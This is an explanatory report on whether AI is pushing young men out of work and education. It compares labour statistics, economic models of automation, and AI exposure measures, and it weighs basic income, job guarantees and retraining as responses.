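# Displacement of young men by advanced AI, and universal basic income, job guarantees and retraining as responses

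## Young men outside work and education, and the three proposed responses

One concern about artificial intelligence is that it will displace young men, either by taking over their jobs or by doing work they would otherwise have been hired to do. The second kind of displacement matters a great deal to those who have not yet had a first job. The three most common policy proposals are a universal basic income, which would pay everyone a regular sum of cash; a job guarantee, which would offer paid work to anyone eligible who wants it; and retraining, which would prepare people for other jobs.

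Jason Mangone, who runs the non-profit More in Common US, and Vicky Hausman, founder of American Service Project, wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* (2026), that without bold action "young people — especially young men — will be the first to fall". They cite falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, and underemployment among recent graduates, but both figures cover women as well as men, so they don't quite support the claim about young men. The only thing they report about young men in particular is that they feel isolation most acutely.

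For AI to be pushing young men in particular out of work and education, three things would have to be true. First, employers would have to be hiring fewer beginners because of AI, not because the economy is weak. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* found that the business cycle matters most, though demand for AI skills explains a meaningful share of young workers' recent troubles. Second, the losses would have to fall harder on young men than on young women or older men. Michael Madowitz found something close to the reverse in *Young Men Are Not the Ones Struggling in the Post-2024 Job Market* (2026), a post for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive US think tank. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the only men whose employment grew were those aged 20 to 24 and those aged 65 and over. However, this is a count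 of men in work over a short period, and it can rise simply because the age group has grown. Third, the men who miss out would have to end up in neither work nor education, rather than taking another job or staying in college longer. The evidence for this depends heavily on which statistic one uses.

### What the statistics count

This debate relies mainly on four measures, which respond differently to the same event. The term readers are most likely to misread is "unemployed". *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), defines an unemployed person as someone who has no job, has looked for one in the last four weeks and could start within two weeks. Anyone else without a job is "economically inactive", whether he is studying, is ill or has given up looking.

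| Measure | Who counts | As a share of | If a jobless man stops looking | If a student quits his part-time job to study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation rate | People working or looking for work | Everyone in the age group | Falls | Falls |
| Employment rate | People working | Everyone in the age group | No change | Falls |
| Unemployment rate | People without work who are looking for it | People working or looking | Falls | Rises slightly |
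| NEET rate | People not in employment, education or training | Everyone in the age group | No change | No change |

Dave Martin, an environmental science graduate who lives with his parents near Milton Keynes, moves between these categories. He told Dazed's *No job, no future?* (2026) that he searches for work for five or six months, gives up for a month or two, then starts again. After four weeks without searching, he no longer counts as unemployed or as part of the labour force, which very slightly lowers the unemployment rate. Under the definition above, he was NEET throughout, until he turned 25 and became too old for the official count.

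The unemployment gap between young men and women also depends on the age band. Fortune (2025) reported that 9.1% of American men aged 20 to 24 were unemployed, compared with 7.2% of women. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a smaller gap for ages 16 to 24 in July 2025, with rates of 11.0% for men and 10.5% for women (*Unemployment rate for youth ages 16 to 24 was 10.8 percent*, 2025).

*What's really going on with men and work?*, a 2026 brief from the American Institute for Boys and Men, has the most useful comparison of the measures for American men. Between 2000 and 2025 the participation rate of men aged 16 to 24 fell from 69% to 57%, the steepest fall of any age group of men, mostly because more of them were in school. The share of young men either working or studying fell only from 91% to 88% over the same years, and their NEET rate has risen only from 10% to 12% since 1990.

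More young men are in school, and those who are enrolled work less. *Gen Z Men at Work*, a 2025 Center for American Progress analysis of nearly fifty years of US survey data, found that about one in three men aged 18 to 25 were in school, compared with roughly one in five in earlier generations, and that male students had become less likely to hold or seek a job. The decline in student work also appears before college. Most of the long-run fall in teenagers' labor force participation comes from fewer of them working during term, according to a separate article from the Center.

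According to the American Institute for Boys and Men's brief, the share of young men who are neither studying, working nor looking for work doubled from 4% in 1990 to 8% in 2024. The NEET rate rose much less over roughly the same period, because fewer NEET young men were looking for work. Of every 100 young men in 1990, about ten were NEET, and six of those were looking for a job. By the mid-2020s, about twelve were NEET and only four of those were looking. These proportions are rough because they combine rounded figures from slightly different years. The increase in young men who are neither studying nor in the labor force can explain only part of the fall in participation. Even if it all came after 2000, it would account for about four of the twelve percentage points lost.

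British rates look much like American ones, although the two don't match exactly because the ONS definition leaves out anybody who has had job-related training in the past four weeks. ONS estimated that 12.5% of men and 12.9% of women aged 16 to 24 were NEET in July to September 2026, or 483,000 men and 476,000 women. Among those who were NEET, 46% of the men were looking for work, against 30% of the women. Over the year the men's rate fell by 0.8 points while the women's rose by 1.0, the opposite of what the claim about young men predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because the men's rate dropped 1.3 points in a single quarter, and ONS warns that quarterly changes are usually no larger than sampling error could produce. An earlier ONS estimate put the total for both sexes at 1,012,000 in January to March.

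Worldwide, most young people who are NEET are women. *ILO: Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* (Kanth, 2026) summarises a study by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency. In 2025 the NEET rate was 13.1% for young men and 27.4% for young women, who were held back by unpaid care, discrimination and a shortage of decent jobs. Since 2023 the rate had risen by 0.2 points for men and 0.5 for women. Concern about young men in particular is therefore about countries like Britain and the United States, where the gap between the sexes has become small. In the 1950s and early 1960s, young American men's employment rate was often more than 30 points above young women's. BLS's *Youth employment–population ratio was higher for men than women in July 2026* (2026) shows a gap of about four points or less since July 2020.

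The ILO study does give some support to the part of the claim about first jobs. *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), based on a Reuters account, reports that the ILO pointed to a decline in clerical, administrative, sales and manufacturing jobs, which have traditionally given school leavers and graduates a way into work. The ILO warned that AI could speed this decline, but it called the long-term effect uncertain and did not single out men.

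### Two groups of young men

The averages mix two sorts of young men who may have little in common beyond their age and the lack of a job.

The older decline in labour force participation has been steeper among men without degrees. Among American men aged 25 to 54, participation has fallen by about 8 percentage points since 1976 for those with a high school education or less, and by about 3 points for those with a bachelor's degree. The American Institute for Boys and Men names import competition and automation as the strongest causes since 2000, apart from ageing. *The Widening Economic and Social Gaps Between Young Men and Women* (Pardue, 2024) covers men aged 25 to 34, most of whom have finished their education, so schooling is a weaker explanation for their absence from the workforce. Their participation fell from 92.4% in August 2004 to 88.8% in August 2024, while women's rose from 72.8%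 to 78.5%. The Spokesman-Review reported that men outside the workforce are also increasingly likely never to have married and to live with their parents, which is why family formation (marrying, moving in with a partner, having children) often comes up in debates about their work.

It is hard to establish why these men are not working. American men past college age mostly cite disability, but a man may lose his job first and report a disability later. Cause and effect are similarly unclear for mental health in Britain. In Dazed's account of a government report by Alan Milburn, 43% of NEET young people named mental health problems as the main reason they could not work, up from 24% in 2011. Lily-Rose Bisson, a 20-year-old from Leeds who had applied for about 200 jobs, told the magazine that the causation runs the other way, with job rejections harming mental health.

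Unemployment among recent male graduates is a newer worry. From 1990 to 2015, Americans aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree had lower unemployment than those without one. Since the pandemic, that advantage has shrunk among men as the rate for graduates has climbed towards the rate for other men their age, and Fore (2025) described the two as roughly the same. For graduates of both sexes, the New York Fed reported unemployment of about 5.7% in early 2026 and underemployment, meaning work in jobs that do not usually need a degree, of 41.5%. However, the Center for American Progress analysis, which runs to June 2025, found that men of this generation had lower unemployment than earlier generations of men at the same age.

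If AI closes off entry-level office jobs, recent graduates should be affected early, and they will show up in the unemployment rate because they are still looking for work. Chatbots did not displace men who stopped looking in 2015, although AI could make it harder for them to return. These men don't count as unemployed, so they show up in the participation and employment rates instead, and they are now too old for the NEET figures, which stop at age 24. The two groups also need different help, because recent graduates have new qualifications but no openings to use them in, while men who have stopped looking may lack qualifications, good health and any contact with employers.

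### Who would get what

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or duty to work. A young man who lives with his parents and neither works nor studies would get it, and so would his sister with a full-time job. It replaces lost income. It does not directly restore lost work or skills, but he could use the money to study, move to a town with more jobs or hold out for a better offer. Most trials test a guaranteed income, which goes only to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, and stops when the trial ends. A negative income tax tops up low incomes with a payment that shrinks as earnings rise, so the sister would get less or nothing.

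Under a job guarantee, the government promises a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one. In its full form, people can keep the job for as long as they want, provided they turn up and do the work. A job guarantee addresses the loss of work, so it provides a wage, a routine, colleagues and experience to put on a job application. Governments more often run subsidised jobs, which are temporary and limited in number, with the state paying all or part of the wage.

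Despite its name, Britain's Jobs Guarantee does not cover every young man without a job. From April 2027, eligible claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can enter the scheme after 12 months out of work, down from 18, according to EconoTimes' *UK Estimates 981,000 Young People Outside Work, Education and Training* (2026). A young man who lives off his parents and never claims the benefit is not eligible, however long he has been at home. The voluntary national service that Mangone and Hausman propose, with places in skilled trades and apprenticeships, is somewhere between a subsidised job and training.

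Retraining pays for a course lasting from a few weeks to a couple of years, on condition that the man enrols and keeps attending. It addresses lost skills, but works only if an employer is hiring at the end. Sectoral training tries to ensure this by preparing people for jobs in one industry, with employers helping to design the course. Staff usually screen applicants, which can shut out the most detached men. Health care and social assistance accounted for 77% of American payroll job growth in 2025, and women hold a large majority of those jobs. The American Institute for Boys and Men wants more men to enter health, education and care. Mangone and Hausman expect standard federal retraining to fail because it treats workers as parts to slot into whatever the economy needs.

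### Why cash can reduce work

The standard economic objection to paying people unconditionally is that they will work less. Suppose a man earns $15 an hour and works 100 hours a month, for $1,500. If he also receives an unconditional $1,000 a month, he has $2,500 for the same work. He needs the next hour's pay less than before, so he may cut his hours or take longer to look for a job. Economists call this the income effect, meaning the change in how much people work because they have more money, when their wage stays the same.

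If the payment instead shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar he earns, as it might under a negative income tax, he keeps $250 of it at 100 hours and has $1,750 in all. He still has more money than he would from wages alone, so the income effect remains. But another hour of work now leaves him only $7.50 better off, because he gains $15 in pay and loses $7.50 of the payment. This lower reward also discourages work, which economists call the substitution effect.

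Leaving taxes aside, a man who works h hours at an hourly wage w has an income of G + wh with a basic income, where G is the full payment. With a negative income tax that withdraws the payment at a rate t, his income is G + (1 − t)wh until his earnings reach G/t and the payment runs out. In the example, that happens when he earns $2,000 a month.

A basic income only partly avoids this problem, because it has to be funded. If the government funds it with a flat income tax at rate t, a worker's income becomes G + (1 − t)wh, the same expression as before, but the lower take-home wage now applies to everyone who pays the tax, including people on high salaries. A trial that is funded by a foundation or a government grant and leaves its participants' taxes unchanged will miss this part of the effect on work.

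How much payments would discourage displaced men from working depends on what AI has done to the jobs. The objection loses much of its force if displacement is severe, because a payment cannot deter men from taking jobs they aren't offered. It is strongest if first jobs survive but become scarcer and worse paid, because a young man who turned one down would lose the experience as well as the wage.

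## Economic models of job loss to general-purpose AI

AI could leave young men with fewer jobs, worse-paid jobs or just different ones. Economists have modeled each outcome, and the results depend mainly on whether people will still have tasks that machines can't do, and how fast those tasks run out.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of these models build on the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*. In the task model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and employers give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A junior accountant might enter invoices, reconcile accounts, chase late payers and sit in on client meetings. Software can take over the first two tasks and leave the others to the accountant.

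When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for each unit of output (the displacement effect). But the product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, which creates work in the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Firms also invent new tasks for people, which always raises the demand for workers. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks and productivity growth both slowed.

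To compare the first two effects, suppose a junior post has ten tasks that each cost $10 in wages, so a unit of output costs $100. AI takes over six of them at a tenth of the labour cost. A unit now costs $46, made up of $40 for the worker's four remaining tasks and $6 for the AI. Unit cost has fallen by 54%, but labour per unit has fallen by 60%, so the firm will keep the same number of juniors only if it sells 2.5 times as much (0.4 × 2.5 = 1).

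Whether the firm can sell that much depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the firm passes on its whole saving and the elasticity is a constant ε, sales rise by a factor of (1/0.46)^ε. Setting this factor equal to 2.5 gives ε = ln 2.5 / ln(1/0.46), or about 1.2. The table shows how junior employment changes at other elasticities, and if the AI saves the firm much less.

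| Elasticity of demand | AI costs a tenth as much as the worker | AI costs half as much as the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down 41% | Down 52% |
| 1 | Down 13% | Down 43% |
| 2 | Up 89% | Down 18% |

Junior workers do worse in the right-hand column, where the AI is more expensive. AI displaces the same amount of labour in both cases, but the expensive AI barely lowers the product's price, so sales grow less. If AI costs half as much as the labour it replaces, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.6 to keep employment from falling.

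The example covers only one occupation, and displaced juniors might find work in another. It also assumes that the junior keeps the other four tasks. An employer might instead give those tasks to a senior colleague and stop hiring juniors, in which case higher sales would not restore the junior job.

Earlier automation did not leave people without work, in large part because new tasks appeared. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks may protect workers less against general-purpose AI. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that people could already do. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading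 the result and judging whether to try again. If AI can do each of those steps, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

### Why beginners may be hit first

The task model doesn't distinguish between younger and older workers. To do that, economists separate codified knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone experienced. A graduate starting his first job has a lot of codified knowledge and little tacit knowledge. Since AI systems learn largely from written material, they compete most directly with the knowledge he has, and they may make his experienced colleagues more productive.

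Employers may be reluctant to teach general skills because they could lose the trained worker to a rival, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. Silicon Continent's essay *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms have got around this by giving juniors routine work that earns money while they learn, so the firm recovers its costs before they can leave. A law firm, for instance, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate brings in much less revenue to cover the cost of training.

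*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models when apprenticeships survive advances in AI. The newer version of the paper divides the output of a fully trained worker by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the novice produces $40 an hour, the trained worker must produce about $109 to reach the threshold. If better AI raises the novice's output to $60, the trained worker must produce about $163. AI can also raise the trained worker's output, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily lower the ratio. Below the threshold, experts have less knowledge left to sell, so training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could cause apprenticeships to collapse.

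Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, reaches a less drastic conclusion. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes as skilled as that expert. Novices want to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skills, because a lender couldn't repossess them. Wages also can't fall below zero, so novices can offer a good mentor only their labour.

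When automation improves, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they let go find work with less skilled experts, who previously couldn't afford to hire. Output rises at first because machines do the routine tasks better. But more of the next generation has learned from less skilled experts, so growth can slow, and in some cases the loss to later generations outweighs the initial gain.

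Ide stresses that the slowdown can happen with no fall in entry-level employment. The young man in his model still has a job but learns less from it. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller, mid-tier firms, as the model would predict, though these reports don't show how common this is.

Beginners can also gain if AI cuts the time an expert needs to supervise each piece of work, because the best experts can then take on more projects and more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence, including weaker employment among junior workers in exposed occupations, fits displacement better. One reason he gives is that current AI may still be "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without saving much, as in the right-hand column of the table. AI has been getting cheaper and more capable quickly, so this may not last.

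### If AI can do every task

So far, there has always been some work that machines couldn't do. Korinek and Suh model what happens as that work runs out. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, while those above it still need a person.

Wages first rise and then fall. As long as machines can do only some of the tasks, the rest become more valuable, because people are scarce and nothing gets finished without them. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually they are no longer scarce, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With K units of machinery for every L workers, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L).

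Automation can raise wages for a long time before they suddenly fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there is ten times as much machinery as labour and tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise until about 80% of tasks are automated, and at around 83% they begin a fall of about 85%. After decades of rising pay, a young man in such an economy could conclude that automation was good for people like him, only for his wages to fall sharply within a few years.

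Machinery also accumulates over time, which pushes wages back up, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- If AI automates 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some always remain, wages keep rising roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year.
- If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
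- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI automates a large share of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The last case is particularly bad for people who are young when it starts. A man who turned 20 then would be 29 before wages recovered, and might have very little work experience.

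These results depend on strong assumptions. The collapse in the 20-year and five-year cases requires an upper limit on how complex human tasks are, so that machines can eventually do all of them. The simulations also assume that all workers are the same and that wages adjust until everyone has work, so they predict low pay rather than unemployment. Adding automated research to the model would raise wages along with other incomes, while adding a fixed supply of land or minerals would lower them. When such an input takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest scenario.

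Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, but focuses on the cost of computing. Suppose it takes $15 worth of computing to do what a warehouse worker does in an hour. No employer will pay the worker more than $15 an hour, because AI can do the work for that price, but an employer might well pay close to $15, because hiring him frees computing for something else. In the long run, a worker's wage can't exceed A × C, where C is the computing needed to replicate the hardest work he can do and A is the value of one unit of computing. Since the economy can always turn more computing into more output, A settles above zero, and so do wages, but they stop growing. Output continues to grow with the supply of computing, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

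Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before such AI existed. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If markets are competitive and they choose not to, they must be earning at least as much outside it. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, such as land or energy, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

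Restrepo's result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that uses no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation is no lower than it would be with no automation. But workers lose the large premium they earn in between, when machines do many of the tasks and people are scarce for the rest. People in rich countries live in that in-between period now. On Korinek and Suh's own starting values, losing the premium would leave wages at a little over a third of their initial level. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out that a man will earn less than his father did.

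The result also concerns the total, so some groups can lose while others gain. Restrepo describes two possible transitions. If computing is scarce, employers automate tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but better algorithms are lacking, a breakthrough can suddenly replace people in a task. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way see their pay drop immediately.

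### Would some work stay human?

The usual reply is that people will always want other people to do some things. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think such jobs could keep wages up, but only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does better, and have enough income to pay for the person's work. Korinek and Suh likewise find that enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even when full automation is possible.

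Restrepo is more sceptical. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. If enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that computing still caps the therapist's wage. This argument seems right where people care about the result, but weaker where they are paying for the human presence itself, as with a live concert or a football match, because no amount of computing can substitute for it.

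Restrepo rejects a second reply, that some human tasks will remain bottlenecks, meaning work the economy can't grow without. He argues that AI must eventually do this work, such as producing energy or doing research, because growth needs ever more of it and a fixed number of people can't supply it. People could keep the work that the economy can grow without, and he suggests hospitality, crafts and entertainment. These jobs might last, but their wages wouldn't rise. Firms would leave them to people because so many people would be available that automating the jobs wouldn't justify the computing power needed.

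### What the models imply for retraining, cash and public jobs

Retraining makes most sense in the basic task model, where automation shrinks some occupations but others grow, so a displaced man can move to other tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, retraining becomes pointless after full automation because all labour earns the same low wage. It is slightly more useful in Restrepo's model, where a man could still gain by learning a skill that takes more computing to replicate.

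The models of entry-level work suggest a different kind of help, a subsidy to employers who take on and train beginners. Classrooms mostly teach codified knowledge, which AI supplies cheaply. Beginners lack the chance to work alongside someone experienced, and in Ide's model they lose out because they can't afford to pay for it. The subsidy would address that directly, though it would do less good in jobs where nobody had much to teach them.

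The case for cash is strongest when wages no longer cover the cost of living. Korinek and Juelfs point out that this could happen even if a flexible market still offered jobs, because those jobs might pay less than a person needs to survive. People would then have to live on savings, investments or benefits, and the median American family's net worth equals only about two years of income. How soon this could happen depends on how fast machines get cheaper. If replacing a worker cost $1 billion and the price halved every two years, the price would fall to $1,000 in about 40 years.

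Korinek and Juelfs don't think a universal basic income is the best policy under present conditions, because benefits aimed at people on low incomes help the neediest more efficiently. They expect a stronger case for a universal income once most people need support. Restrepo also mentions a universal income, as well as treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either policy would need revenue from something other than wages.

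When people with low productivity work less because they have more money (the income effect), Korinek and Juelfs count the extra leisure as a benefit and add that the smaller supply of workers raises wages for everyone else. In their model, the lowest wage a person will accept rises with his income from other sources. A young man whose parents house and feed him will therefore give up on badly paid work sooner than one who pays rent, even without government payments.

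Korinek and Juelfs conclude that if output becomes high enough, society should phase out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. This is troubling for young men, because nearly all beginners produce little. But the model treats productivity as fixed. A 20-year-old who produces little now may produce a lot at 35 if somebody trains him, but probably won't if he stays at home. Phasing out the least productive first would therefore cut off the supply of experienced workers, which is a problem as long as the economy needs them.

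In these models, public jobs are hard to justify if work provides only pay, since the government could give people the money instead. Korinek and Juelfs identify two other benefits that could justify them. Work may benefit other people, for example through social ties and political stability, or it may benefit the worker in ways he doesn't foresee. Their example of the second is someone who spends his days in loneliness but would be happier in a job with a regular schedule and company. The right subsidy is the sum of the two benefits. If an hour's work is worth $3 to other people and $2 to the worker in benefits he overlooks, the government should add $5 to his hourly wage. Some jobs have harmful effects of the same kinds, through traffic or competition for status, and for those the formula gives a tax.

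Korinek and Juelfs doubt that public jobs are the best long-run answer. Losing a job damages people's health, families and social lives, yet retirement tends to make them happier, which suggests that much of the harm comes from what society thinks of people without work. They would support jobs for those who want them during the transition and look for other sources of purpose and company afterwards. But the comparison may not apply to a man of 22. A retired man has had a career, and usually has savings and often a family, whereas a young man without work may have none of these.

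### Applying the models to young men

None of these models distinguishes men from women. Only the training models distinguish beginners from experienced workers, and in Ide's model all beginners are identical. A prediction about young men would also have to include at least the jobs they hold and how AI changes the demand for each.

Young women could easily lose more jobs to AI than young men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts junior office jobs by 20% and increases manual jobs by 5%. If 30% of working young men and 50% of working young women have office jobs, and everyone else does manual work, men's employment falls by 2.5% and women's by 7.5%. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a similar shift, with employment moving from cognitive occupations to all others in every scenario, and wages in those other occupations growing faster than they would without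 AI. AI could benefit a young electrician while depriving a male graduate of his first office job. The electrician would lose that advantage if robots became able to do manual work cheaply.

The arithmetic also assumes that nobody changes occupation. Young men would do worse than it predicts if they were slower than young women to move into growing fields such as health care, or if their parents' support let them hold out longer for the jobs they had expected. To predict marriage and births, a model would also have to include how men's earnings compare with women's and how much that matters to couples.

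## Measures of which jobs AI can do, and how many young men hold them

The models in the previous section depend on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. Economists estimate this share with exposure scores. Most of these scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about a thousand occupations.

### How researchers build an exposure score

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for each task, with no loss of quality. Human raters familiar with OpenAI's models judged some of the 19,265 tasks, and GPT-4, then the company's leading model, judged all of them. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, 0.5 if the chatbot would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's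 score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

A hypothetical office clerk has four core tasks, which count double, and two minor ones. A chatbot alone could halve the time for two core tasks and one minor task. Halving the time for a third core task would take extra software, so that task gets half weight. AI can't help much with the remaining two. The score is (2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 × 2)/10, or 0.6. It would be 0.5 if tasks that need extra software counted for nothing, and 0.7 if they counted in full. Across all occupations, scores based on human ratings averaged 0.14 when those tasks counted for nothing, 0.30 at half weight and 0.46 at full weight.

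The other approach is to look at what people already use AI for. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, matches conversations and automated requests to O*NET tasks. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude gets enough work-related use for it. The task gets full weight if Claude does it outright and half weight if Claude helps a person do it.

Scores based on use are much lower. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33% of them in usage data from 2025. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, were in occupations with no measurable coverage. The measure excludes work people do with other companies' models, and it is probably already too low. Claude users whom Anthropic began surveying in April 2026 reported that AI could do more of their work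 than the usage data implied, though they are unlikely to be typical workers.

### What the scores leave out

Neither kind of score shows whether employers will replace workers. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sets of scores to sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high, and warns that a category is "not a worker replacement estimate". In the earlier example of a junior post, AI took over six tasks out of ten in every case, so the exposure score would be the same whether employment halved or nearly doubled.

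Exposure scores also apply to whole occupations, so a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts all day gets the same score as a partner who spends the day with clients, although AI can do far more of the junior's work. The scores therefore probably understate the risk to beginners in professional jobs.

Many of the ratings are also old. The theoretical scores that BLS uses assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and most of the sources cover only language. The ratings are also hard to update. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three newer models rated jobs using the 2023 rules, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, which would include many skilled trades. They agreed much more about purely physical work, so a low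 score is more trustworthy for a labourer than for an electrician.

An occupation's rank can depend on whether the measure is based on what AI could do or on how much it is used now. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use.

### Exposure among young men and young women

Young men are less exposed to AI than young women on the available measures. *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the first breakdown by sex from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the payroll company ADP, which track 4.6 million workers. Among those aged 22 to 25, 32.4% of men and 43.8% of women worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In the two most exposed fifths combined, the shares were 50.5% of men and 65.0% of women.

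On these figures, young women are about 1.35 times as likely as young men to hold one of the most exposed jobs. Lichtenberg also cites an International Labour Organization finding that the share of jobs exposed to generative AI is almost twice as high for women as for men. That finding isn't specific to workers in their early twenties, so the two ratios don't have to match.

Still, almost a third of young men in the sample hold highly exposed jobs, and graduates are likely to be overrepresented among them. Cerquitelli (2026) found in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* that exposure in male-dominated occupations is concentrated in skilled, well-paid work. In female-dominated occupations it is fairly even across the pay scale, so a woman in a low-paid job is more likely to be exposed than a man in one. Cerquitelli also found that female-dominated occupations are more exposed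 to language models, and male-dominated ones to AI more broadly.

A payroll sample excludes young men without jobs. Their exposure to AI depends on which jobs they could otherwise have got, and men without degrees mostly compete for different jobs than graduates do.

### Where young men without degrees work

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, compares the jobs of Americans aged 22 to 27 with and without a four-year degree.

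| Occupation group | Young graduates | Young workers without a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Management, business and finance | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Services | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Sales | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| Farming, construction, repair and production | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Transport and moving materials | 2.7% | 11.3% |

EPI also scores exposure on a scale where the average occupation is 0. Young graduates average 1.00 and young workers without degrees average −0.61.

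Both columns of the table include women, so they understate how much manual work young men do. The last two rows add up to about 33% of young workers without degrees. Men are much more likely than women to hold these jobs at every age, according to BLS, so the share for men must be higher. If at least half of the group is male, the share for men is between 33% and 66%.

The difference is clearer in the most common individual jobs. According to a Pew Research Center analysis of 2023 data, summarised in GOBankingRates' *9 Most Common Jobs for People Without a College Degree*, the top three jobs for young men without degrees were driving, construction and moving freight. Young women without degrees were concentrated in jobs such as customer service and home health care. Language models can't lift boxes or pour concrete, but customer service representatives have the second-highest exposure of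 any occupation in Anthropic's ranking.

Occupations with low entry requirements also tend to be less exposed. O*NET sorts occupations into five levels by how much preparation they need. Eloundou and colleagues found that no workers in the lowest level, which takes about three months of preparation, were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% of workers in the fourth level. Some young men without degrees are still exposed, because nearly a quarter of the young non-graduates in EPI's table work in offices or sales.

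### Which exposed workers could find other work

Exposure matters less to someone who can easily change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The index gives equal weight to workers' readily spendable savings, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, how dense the job market is where they live, and the share of them aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

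Of the 37.1 million American workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptability. Most of these are secretaries, receptionists and office clerks, and Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. That leaves roughly 850,000 men of all ages, so young men are only a small part of the group.

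The index may overstate how well exposed young men will fare, because it uses the typical savings of everyone in an occupation. A 23-year-old financial analyst is therefore credited with money that his older colleagues have saved. The main version also treats old age, but not youth, as a handicap. Manning and Aguirre tested versions that include the share of workers under 25, and clerical workers still ranked as the most vulnerable, but they give no separate result for young men.

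Younger workers do lose earnings when they are displaced. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2003 study by Kletzer and Fairlie in which displaced young men's earnings fell by 18.3% at first and were still 9.1% down five years later. The index also assumes that a worker has a job to lose and other occupations to move to. It is little help in assessing the prospects of graduates who have not found work, or the effects if AI reduces hiring in several related occupations at once.

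Skilled trades do well on both counts. Manning and Aguirre list electricians and firefighters among the occupations with low exposure and high adaptability.

### How long manual work stays out of reach

Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs less exposed to language models tended to score higher on older measures of exposure to robotics, so low exposure to language models doesn't mean a job is safe from robots.

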